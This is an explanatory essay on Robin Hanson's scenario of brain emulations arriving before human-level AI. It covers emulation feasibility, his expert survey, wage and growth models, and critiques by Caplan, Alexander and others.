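# Robin Hanson's scenario of brain emulations arriving before human-level AI

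## What an em is, and why Hanson expected ems first

An em, short for "brain emulation", is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one. The American economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that ems may arrive before anyone can design software as capable as a human, and that the economy would change radically soon afterwards.

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University, but he began in physics and researched artificial intelligence from 1985 to 1993, first at the aerospace company Lockheed and then at NASA. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) is a short essay that set out his argument, using the word "upload" for what he now calls an em. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the resulting society at book length. In that society, copied workers do most jobs for wages close to the cost of running them, and economic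 output may double every few weeks.

An alternative to ems is human-level AI, which is software that can do nearly all the mental work people do but isn't copied from a brain. In 1994 Hanson was mainly thinking of hand-coded AI, in which programmers write the machine's abilities directly. Today's language models are trained AI, whose abilities come from fitting a large neural network to data.

### Three technologies

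Whole brain emulation, the technique that would produce an em, needs cheap, fast computers, detailed brain scans, and models of every type of brain cell. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that none of these was good enough yet but all of them probably would be within roughly a century.

Hanson's 1994 essay assumes that running a brain model at ordinary human speed takes a computer with 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. The scan has to show which cells, of which types, connect to which others, and pick up chemical as well as spatial detail. Hanson explained in a talk on *The Age of Em* that each cell model must describe how one kind of cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

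*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), the fullest early engineering study, came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. It divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the images into a software model, and simulating that model together with a body and surroundings. When asked how detailed the model would have to be, most participants chose a level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons with changing synapses and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. They thought this would require a microscope that could resolve blocks of brain tissue measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes came close to that resolution, but they show little of a cell's chemical state. In 2008 it was also an open question whether anyone could work out what a synapse does from how it looks.

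### The argument of 1994

Hanson begins by arguing that computers get steadily faster and cheaper, so at some point they will match the brain's raw computing power, however well anyone understands thinking by then. He suspected that the hardware of 1994 might already be enough for a slow AI with little need to deal with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer. If he was right, software was already the obstacle to building one.

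Hanson then supposes that designing intelligence stays hard. The brain is among the most complex systems known, and building something equally capable from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever take on. Although software improves, so that a programmer in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could, the brain's "software" might still be beyond anyone's skill when the hardware is ready. Hanson offers little evidence for this. In a footnote, he calls it his impression from nine years of AI research and adds that many researchers disagree. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of the 2016 book identifies the same supposition, that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand, as among the most uncertain in the scenario.

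The next premise is that neuroscientists learn to identify small units of the brain, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, that have a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect one another. They must also find a good enough rule for how each unit's state changes as signals reach it. Hanson thinks such rules must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances. He thinks the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that quantum gravity plays an important part in the brain is extremely unlikely. He grants that the rules may be hard to find.

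In the remaining step, technicians take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. If each modeled unit responds as the original did, the whole should produce the same sort of outputs from the same inputs, even if it misses some details. No step requires anyone to understand how the brain produces language or plans a week's work.

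Hanson compares brain emulation to porting software. A company that wants to use an old program on a new computer can study what the program does and write a new version, which is roughly the approach AI researchers take. It can also write an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. The emulator's programmer has to know the old machine's instructions thoroughly but doesn't need to know how the program works.

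Hanson says that an em would have to act just as if it had feelings, because it acts like the original brain, and that many people would therefore believe it had them. He does not say whether it would actually have experiences.

### Where the porting analogy strains

A programmer porting old software usually has a manual for the old machine, but nobody has one for the brain. The analogy therefore holds only if the brain can be described at some level that would make a manual possible. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that large-scale events don't depend on the fine detail of events on a much smaller scale. Computers have this property, so an emulator can track bits and ignore the underlying electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, because predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation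 would be infeasible if the brain also lacked scale separation. They expected small trial emulations to settle the question by comparing simulated tissue with real tissue.

They accept the analogy's central idea, that a complete account of the brain's parts is logically separate from an account of why those parts are arranged as they are. A full list of the parts and their interactions might still not show how the brain produces intelligence. In practice, though, they think an emulation project would need some understanding of function. Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and some knowledge of high-level behaviour to judge whether a simulation is working.

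According to Hanson, an upload that was nearly right but got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or try to kill itself. Employers would have no use for it, so most of the economic reward comes at the end of the project.

### A century for ems, centuries for AI

The essay gives no dates. In the book, Hanson estimates that ems will arrive within about a century, and that other AI will by then have come less than halfway to human level. For the second estimate, he draws on an informal survey he conducted.

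In 2012, Hanson went back to a conference on probability in AI and tried to judge how far the field had come since he had worked in it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports his estimate that in twenty years the field had moved 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he put the question to experts he met at talks, workshops and private events. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years before, because in hindsight anyone can draw its boundaries around whatever went well.

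| Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
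| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given |
| David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster of late |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster of late |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster of late |
| Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given |

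AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, keeps a similar list in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

Dividing twenty years by the fraction of the distance covered in each answer gives a forecast of the total time needed, which is 400 years at 5 percent and 200 at 10 percent. Hanson concluded that at least a century remained, and perhaps many centuries. At these rates, a field would cover 25 to 50 percent of the distance in a century, which gives his "less than halfway." In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts subtracted the time already gone and arrived at a median of 372 years, counting from 2020. A 5 percent answer from 2012 gives the same figure, because 400 years less the 20 already covered and the 8 from 2012 to 2020 is 372.

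Hanson's sample was small, about fifteen people he happened to run into. Their answers varied widely. Husfeldt's implies a wait of about four thousand years, while Faltings thought his field had passed human level two decades earlier. Getting a single date from these answers requires assuming, as AI Impacts states, that human-level AI arrives when the middle subfield reaches human level.

In 2016 AI Impacts ran a larger survey, putting nearly the same question to machine learning researchers without requiring twenty years' experience, and used 107 of the answers. The median wait was 36 years from 2020. Hanson pointed out that he had questioned only veterans, so AI Impacts looked at the respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield. The median for these eight people was 142 years, compared with 24 for respondents with under ten years. The veterans may have been more realistic because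 they had seen more. Or most of the progress may have been recent, and the veterans averaged it with earlier, slower decades. Two thirds of all the respondents said that progress was speeding up, which fits the second explanation.

Whether ems arrive before human-level AI depends on which group's estimate we use. If ems come about a century after 2016, they would arrive some decades before the veterans' date of 2162 for human-level AI, but long after the full sample's date of 2056.

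The division also assumes a constant pace, but the field's main input was growing exponentially. Over the twenty years that the first respondents were judging, the computing power available to AI researchers rose roughly a thousandfold. Continuing "at the same rate" for 372 years would require it to grow by a further factor of about 10^56, which is well past physical limits. It seems more reasonable to expect faster progress over the later part of the distance than the earlier part, and in that case the division is of very little use for predicting dates.

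The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a different complaint in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which generally predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years, and relied on his own conversations instead. According to AI Impacts, Hanson's reasons are that such forecasts shift when the question is reworded, and that people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. But Alexander found no sign that Hanson had asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. Hanson's estimate of a century for ems rested on a few hopeful articles by futurists. Hanson had also argued that increasing research funding produces a much less than proportional increase in progress, so AI's growing budgets would not speed it up much. Alexander traced the citation for this to a paper on government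 funding and crop yields. The complaint about neuroscientists is more damaging, because a claim about which technology comes first needs comparable evidence on both, and Hanson had questioned experts only on AI.

### Brain-inspired AI

Even if AI is hard to design from scratch, ems may not come first, because brain research may help AI designers before it produces an em. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that simulating every molecule would take too much computing power, so people building ems must take shortcuts. To know which shortcuts are safe, they must understand some of the principles by which the mind works. AI designers can use that understanding too, without waiting for a complete scan.

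Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists cannot explain. Hanson replied that they need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why that works at higher levels of organisation. On this view, emulators simplify only the processes inside each cell. A neuroscientist might learn that a short equation can replace some chemical cascade and still not know how billions of such cells, wired in a particular way, understand a sentence.

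That answers the objection as the reader put it, but not every version of it. A cell model must include the rules of plasticity, by which neurons and their connections change as a brain learns. An engineer who had those rules might apply them to a fresh network and let it learn, without decoding how an adult brain is organised. Partial success is also more useful to an AI designer than to someone building an em. A nearly correct em would be insane, but a slightly wrong account of how the visual system works might still improve machine vision within a year. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI and pattern recognition among the uses for partial results, and they mention that AI might overtake emulation.

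Alexander adds that engineers have often succeeded without copying biology: they built cars without imitating muscle, the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings, and power stations do not run on the chemistry of cells. Another of Hanson's readers had a good reply, which was that people rode horses long before they built cars, and sent messages by pigeon long before they flew. In both cases they used a finished piece of biology without knowing how to make one. An em would be closer to the horse than to a mechanical imitation of a horse, provided the brain consists of very many parts of rather few types, so that a scan can supply most of the design. These examples don't show whether the brain is built that way, which is a question for neuroscience.

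### The order and the consequences

Hanson has always been surer about what a world with cheap ems would be like than about whether ems will come before other human-level AI. In an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he described *The Age of Em* as an analysis of what happens if ems are the first cheap human-level AI. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, he claimed more expertise on the scenario's consequences than on its likelihood. He told Horgan that any important scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book.

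Hanson later made his case for the book's relevance depend even less on ems coming first. In the book, he put the chance that its analysis would prove a useful guide at 5 percent or more, without taking any of its assumptions as given. In a subsequent post on Overcoming Bias, he raised this to 80 percent, though he had not become more confident that ems would come first. He had come to think that software would take over mental work gradually, through many separate improvements, and that brains would stay better at some tasks for a long time. Ems that arrived late would then still find work, and the book would remain relevant even if they earned only a tenth of the world's income.

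So the economics can apply even if ems do not come first, but only if somebody still wants to hire them. The 1994 essay states that uploads make money for their backers because, without human-level AI, human minds remain productive. If AI could already do every job more cheaply than an em, nobody would have a commercial reason to copy one.

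## How copying workers pushes wages toward subsistence

In his 1994 essay, Hanson explains how ems would affect wages with the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to fund a copy of her. For simplicity, Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start from scratch. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

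If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can start without a gift, because it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lawyer's own feelings move the threshold a little, since she may enjoy the company of her copies but each one competes with her for work. Together, these factors set her reservation wage, the lowest expected pay at which she will agree to another copy.

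An em contract lawyer who is willing to work above some minimum wage keeps making copies of herself as long as contract lawyers earn more than that. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes pay down, until pay reaches her minimum. It would make little difference if most ems refused to take part, because Hanson's argument requires only enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep wages high. Pay then falls close to the lowest wage that any one capable em lawyer will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their work, and copies of one woman make up a large share of the profession.

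Copying can also lower wages in trades where no em is trained. If the wage exceeds an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the job, lenders will fund copies who intend to learn it. Hanson expected this to take time, since people learn most jobs by working alongside others. Early ems would also lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. And a family of near-identical minds might do badly at work that needs a variety of ideas.

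Training costs could also hold wages up. A family of copies that has paid for expensive training might limit its own numbers and charge more than it costs to run one more copy, as software companies do. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson said some "open source" ems would limit this markup by letting anyone who paid for the hardware copy them. Better workers could then charge extra only for their extra ability.

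### Which ems multiply

The lawyer's threshold might be far above subsistence. Hanson grants that few of the people today who would make productive ems would work for a bare living. But he expects attitudes to change, because an em who accepts less pay can fill more jobs with its copies, and those copies share its values far more reliably than children share their parents'. Investors would speed up this change by seeking out capable people with unusually low wage demands, who are the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson means low pay per unit of work, so a very fast worker can be cheap even at a high hourly rate. Attitudes to death would shift too, because an em who thinks that ending a copy is little worse than forgetting a drunken party will take short or risky jobs that others refuse.

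Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, the most successful em families will be those that earn the highest long-term return on what they spend, whether on copies, skills or leisure. An em that is reluctant to copy itself falls behind. One that makes copies just because it likes having many of them multiplies for a while but then loses out to families that invested more carefully. Spending that keeps workers productive survives this competition, while "frills" that don't pay for themselves disappear, so Hanson does not conclude that ems would become as poor as possible. Below some standard of living, a further cut would also reduce an em's output so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. Replying to Bayesian Investor's review, Hanson guessed that a typical em would live about 10 percent above subsistence.

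The argument that wages fall all the way to subsistence is weaker than the lawyer example. Ordinary self-interest and a working credit market are enough to bring pay down to the lowest wage at which someone will still copy themselves. Pay falls from there to subsistence only if the first ems include very unusual people, or if copying goes on for enough rounds that values drift. Both cases also require that no family of copies manages to restrain competition.

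### Falling wages in a richer economy

In a footnote to the essay, Hanson suggests a standard model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. A simple version is

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is capital, such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. The exponents are a common textbook choice. Competing employers pay each worker what one more worker adds to output, which here is (2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3).

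Suppose people earn 100, ems can do every job equally well and will work for 5, and the amount of capital stays fixed. The wage has to fall by a factor of 20. Because the wage is proportional to the cube root of capital per worker, the number of workers must grow by a factor of 20^3, or 8,000. Output then grows by a factor of 8,000^(2/3), or 400.

| For each original human worker | Before ems | After ems |
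|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 1 | 8,000 |
| Wage of each worker | 100 | 5 |
| Total wages | 100 | 40,000 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 20,000 |
| Total output | 150 | 60,000 |

Each worker earns a twentieth of the old wage, but there are 8,000 times as many workers, so total wages rise 400-fold. The return on each unit of capital also rises 400-fold, because far more workers now want to use it. When an audience member asked Hanson in 2012 how wages could fall in a booming economy, he answered that the population grows much faster than wages fall.

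In a comment on Econlib, Hanson described the em world as a subsistence economy, which mostly produces the computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication its workers need to keep going. In the example, most of the 40,000 in wages would be spent on these necessities, so that part of the output would not be available for anyone to enjoy.

The fall in wages depends most on the assumption that ems are perfect substitutes for people. If some essential work still needed a biological person, the abundance of other labour would make that person more valuable, and some human wages could rise. The fall also depends on capital being fixed, because the wage would stay at 100 if machines and buildings multiplied as fast as workers. Over time the owners of capital would reinvest and the stock would grow, but any rise in pay would make further copies worthwhile, so willing ems would bring the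 wage back to 5 as long as they could multiply faster than everything else.

Under the formula, labour also receives two thirds of output no matter how many workers share the equipment. That fraction is probably too high when 8,000 workers use equipment that one used before. If workers could do very little without more equipment, output would grow much less than 400-fold, and total wages might fall.

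### What people would live on

A person who competes with ems in the example also earns 5, which is enough to run an em but not to buy a person's food and housing. Hanson said in 2012 that people could not survive on wages in a world of cheap robots of any kind, and that only "very draconian" worldwide intervention could stop wages from falling. People would have to live on what they owned.

In the example, the income of someone with an average holding of capital rises from 150 to 20,005. Someone with only half a percent of the average holding breaks even, because the higher return on capital makes up for the lost wage. The income of a person with no capital drops from 100 to 5.

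Hanson's 1994 claim that almost everyone could gain therefore depended on who owned which assets. He imagined that most people would hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, and that ems would spend much of their wages repaying those loans. He advised readers to diversify, and even to look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages. He predicted that many people would not do so and would later ask politicians to fix their mistake.

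If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax ems and their copies and give the money to those who lost out. The tax would slow the growth of wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than in a world without ems. He thought a ban would do more harm. One country's ban would only move the work elsewhere, and people might secretly evade a worldwide one. Computers would keep improving, so the first ems to appear after a long delay would be cheap to copy and very fast. A few dozen early ems might then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance, which would make the change more sudden and more unequal.

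In the example, a tax of 1 percent on income from capital, shared equally among the original workers, would pay each of them 200, twice their old wage. Hanson himself proposed taxing the ems instead. He noted that, counted per copy, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, and he warned that especially heavy taxes on ems could endanger the peace. Either tax would raise plenty to redistribute, but only if someone were willing and able to collect it.

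Hanson later proposed a private alternative in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He notes that most people own little besides their ability to earn, so without charity or insurance they might starve if machines took most jobs. He would first define that event, perhaps as a fall in labour force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years, before a set date. Someone then splits a share of a global index fund into two claims. Workers buy the claim that becomes the full share if the event happens, and investors buy the other, which becomes the full share if it doesn't.

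Exactly one claim will pay out, so nobody has to act as an insurer and risk bankruptcy. If the whole share costs $100 and the workers' claim sells for $4, the investors' claim should sell for $96. The prices would also give a public estimate of how likely mass job loss is. As the date approached, workers would switch to claims with later dates.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a risk of 1 percent a year would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, that buys a payout of $30,000, which would replace only one year's wages from a job that was permanently lost. The payout would be enough only if it grew enormously after the event, as capital income does in the worked example. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader objected that few workers could afford cover that would support them indefinitely, and another answered that they could build it up slowly. Workers with no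 money to spare could not do that. Hanson suggests that technology firms might buy the claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens. He warns against relying on local taxes instead, since a whole region might do badly at once. People without assets would thus depend on an employer or a government having acted in advance, or on charity afterwards.

### Working life among the copies

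In his 2012 talk, Hanson supposed that most ems might descend from about 300 people, with trillions of copies in all. Employers would copy whole teams to keep friends and lovers together, and most work would happen in virtual offices. Managers would run faster than their staff, since one boss at 21 times the usual speed could replace 21 bosses who had to hold meetings with one another. The cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, so an em who was no longer competitive could retire cheaply by running at a thousandth of the usual speed.

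Many copies would exist only for a single task. Hanson's example is a plumber who remembers working two hours a day. Each morning, a thousand copies of him each start a two-hour job. When the jobs end, 999 copies stop for good, and the last one takes the rest of the day off. *The Age of Em* calls such short-lived copies "spurs". According to Slate Star Codex, the book suggests that many would last about an hour, because people today need a break about that often.

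### Docile workers and rich humans

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, accepted the premise of ems for the sake of argument but disputed much of what Hanson concluded from it. In his Econlib review, he asked why employers who can choose a few hundred people out of billions wouldn't choose the most robot-like ones, workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. He also expected ems to be slaves, because most people would see them as machines and the law would treat them that way. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he added that docile slaves are more profitable, since their owners don't have to spend anything to frighten them into obedience.

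Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how readily they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He added that most people in history have not been slaves, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He thought the best comparison for ems is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not driven by fear of torture.

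Caplan replied to Hanson that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they did complex work quickly in fear of their lives. Slave owners often couldn't tell how much a slave was able to produce, so harsh quotas led to a lot of wasteful punishment, but an employer with thousands of copies of one person would know very accurately how much that person could produce. This is a good point, and Hanson's comparison with today's top performers doesn't answer it, because they can all quit. Hanson gives a better reply in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, where he notes that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

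Much of the wage argument holds whether or not ems are slaves, because a slave em costs its owner roughly what a subsistence worker costs an employer. Hanson said in 2012 that most of his predictions hold whether a new em takes out a loan or belongs to somebody. His detailed claims about em society depend more on the answer. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80 percent of their claims wrong. Hanson counted only 63 percent from Caplan's own notes, and attributed half of those to the assumption that ems are literally robot-like.

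Caplan's other main complaint was that Hanson neglects biological humans. In a later Econlib post, Caplan estimated that they get about 2 percent of the book. Hanson calls them marginal, yet in his scenario they own most of the wealth. Caplan compared them to a car company's shareholders, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars. Hanson answered that very little happens to humans in an em era that lasts only a year or two. Caplan found this bizarre, since nearly everyone would become a rich person of leisure almost overnight, with large effects on families, politics and religion.

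He also doubted that humans would keep their wealth. Hanson hopes that ems would treat humans as we treat retirees, whom we don't rob, partly because doing so would threaten laws that everyone relies on. But ems would live through many generations in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, Caplan calculated, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent. That corresponds to about a hundred generations with an independent risk in each. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but the point matters, because everything humans live on in this scenario depends on property rights that ems would have to respect for what feels to them like millennia. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could give few guarantees. (Caplan himself thought docile ems would pose no serious threat.)

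### Alexander's stripped-down ems

Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex review, accepted most of the economics but worried about where it leads. Hanson allows that engineers might make small changes to em minds, such as reducing sexual desire, but Alexander expected much larger ones. He thought employers could give every worker the equivalent of a perfected stimulant, because ems have no bodies to suffer side effects and could be restored from a saved copy if anything went wrong. Employers could also control the parts of the brain that produce reward, so that an em wanted only to do its job. He saw little difference between such a world and an economy of algorithms trading with one another for nobody's benefit.

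Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that human habits are more useful than Alexander thinks. He argued that breaks raise productivity both by improving motivation and by letting the mind wander, which helps workers notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who build relationships also often do better than those who stick to the immediate task. Hanson added that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the sort of person an em economy would copy more or less as he is.

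This answer is reasonable for the first ems, because nobody would understand their brains well enough to improve them much, but it is less convincing for later ones. By Hanson's own account of selection, a change that made an em slightly cheaper without hurting its work would spread through an industry, and friendship or idle thought might not always improve the work enough to justify its cost. Hanson offered no long-term assurances on this, and his reply did not address control of the reward centres.

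### Workers who don't have to agree

A firm that owns a human-level AI does not need a worker's consent to copy it. The firm runs another copy whenever the copy would earn more than it costs to run. No worker holds out for a wage above that cost or decides whether a loan is worth repaying, and the firm does not have to wait for selection to favour undemanding personalities. Hanson's argument that em workers would keep their breaks and friendships applies only if the AI also needs them.

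The effect on human pay does not depend on any of this. Hanson derived it in 2012 for robots in general, meaning machines that a factory can make and that substitute for most of what people do on the job. The worked example also applies to these robots, except that the 40,000 in wages goes to their owners, who pay the running costs and keep any surplus. In 1994 he compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, and concluded that there would be hardly any point in working.

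Em wages fall because enough ems are willing to work for low pay. With AI, the competition has to come from the systems' owners. If a single firm controlled the only capable AI, it could limit the number of copies and charge just under the human wage. With several rival systems, the price would move toward the cost of running them, plus whatever their developers could recover for training.

Today's trained AI only partly meets the assumption of perfect substitution. While people are still needed for some of the work, cheaper AI can raise the value of what they do, and wages need not fall as they do in the example. When Hanson proposed his insurance, ChatGPT was already in use and many people were warning that AI might soon take all the jobs. He thought it plausible that machines would someday displace most workers, perhaps quite suddenly, but was fairly sure that most investors still saw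 the risk as remote. He saw this as a reason to buy early, while cover was cheap. He had given similar advice in a 1994 footnote, telling readers to prepare for AI arriving first the same way they would for ems, by saving more and diversifying their assets.

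## Why an em economy would grow so fast

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks or months, and he has two separate arguments for this. One extrapolates from past jumps in the growth rate, and the other starts from the idea that factories could make workers as well as machines.

### Eras of growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the last two million years into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with a steady growth rate. Its data are mostly estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of this period, but people in poor societies mostly lived near subsistence, so De Long inferred output from population estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, partly from genetics, and fitted a curve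 to the resulting 54 points. The curve allows each transition between eras to be abrupt or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

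Hanson gets the last column by dividing the industrial doubling time, 6.3 years, by each past speed-up. The figure is 6.3 rather than 15 because on his curve the world is about halfway through a slow change from farming growth to industrial growth. Brain size isn't economic output, but he includes it as the growth that mattered before there were people.

Hanson estimated when the next era might start by assuming that each era enlarges the economy by a similar factor. On that assumption, the next era should have started in 1976 or 1996, or should start in 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. He also refitted the curve using only data up to 1900. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industrial growth overtakes farming growth moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than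 his dates.

### What a few transitions can show

The table contains only two economic transitions, or three if the growth of brains is included. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, points out that there is no strong reason for eras of growth to follow a pattern, but he finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days.

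The estimate of about two weeks also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson tried a simpler curve, the sum of four exponentials, and it fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent. That curve splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, so the next doubling time could be from two and a half weeks to four years.

Some evidence now counts against the starting figure of 6.3 years. Hanson's preferred curve implies output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years around 2020, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If we start from 15 years instead, the speed-ups in the table give a doubling time of three to five weeks. Hanson's popular article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compares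 a doubling time of 15 years with farming's 900, which makes the industrial speed-up only 60-fold. Another 60-fold speed-up would give a doubling time of three months, although the article puts the range at a week to a month.

History may not divide into eras. In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, apart from random shocks. One reason might be that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use. Most of the historical data fall near the middle of the range his model predicts. Output reaches infinity when the model is extended into the future, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but he thinks the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population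 growth has instead slowed since the late 1960s.

Better data might show whether growth came in distinct eras or accelerated smoothly, but Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on foraging and early farming are "pretty poor". Growth has sped up enormously before, so another large jump is not absurd. The record is too thin to show how large that jump would be, and it doesn't identify a cause.

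### Workers from factories

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that an em economy would grow so fast because factories could make workers as well as machines. Factories can already produce machines quickly, but the number of people to use them grows slowly. As Hanson put it in his 2012 talk, a person with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than a person with 500. In the formula used earlier for wages, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both capital and workers doubles output. If factories made both, each round of investment would therefore be as productive as the last.

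Suppose that factories and ems together produce their own value in two months, and that their owners reinvest half of the output. In a year they produce six times their own value and add three times their value to the stock, so the growth rate is 3 per year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is ln 2 / 3 years, or about 2.8 months, and the economy grows 20-fold in a year. In general,

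doubling time = ln 2 × production time / share reinvested

| Time to produce own value | 25% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 100% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8 months | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 2 months | 5.5 months | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 months | 17 months | 8.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 20 months | 55 months | 28 months | 14 months |

To double every month, an economy that reinvests half its output has to produce its own value in about three weeks. Hanson thinks this is plausible because factories today usually take between a few weeks and a few months to double capital. But a car factory that ships its own value in cars within months has bought steel, electronics and power from other firms. Growth depends on how long the whole supply chain, including the mines and power stations, takes to reproduce itself, and that is much longer.

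Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant, A, times capital, K. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models are fragile, since even slightly diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to normal. That is true, but the return to normal could be a long way off. If output rose with capital to the power of 0.9, capital would have to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate halved.

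### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, avoids the knife edge by assuming diminishing returns from the start. In his simplest version,

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can do a human's job. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

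At first, a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Cheaper computers still help, because they do work that makes human labour more valuable, and wages rise. When computers become cheap enough, investors start buying machine workers, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices do. The steady growth rates before and after that point are

before: (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

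after: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. The economy then grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine workers and 45 percent after, so its doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. With machine workers, falling computer prices lower the cost of labour as well as computing, which makes the top of the fraction five times larger. Investors can also add to the stock of labour, which halves the bottom of the fraction.

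Nearly all of this acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If p were zero, the second formula would give about 4.3 percent a year, no faster than before. Making workers in factories would still cause a boom, but under these assumptions diminishing returns would end it. Hanson instead expects computers to improve faster in a larger economy that makes and uses more of them. When he adds this kind of learning to the model, shifting less than a twentieth of labour's role to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and slightly more automation makes growth accelerate without limit. This version is a poor guide to actual growth rates because such a small change has such a large effect.

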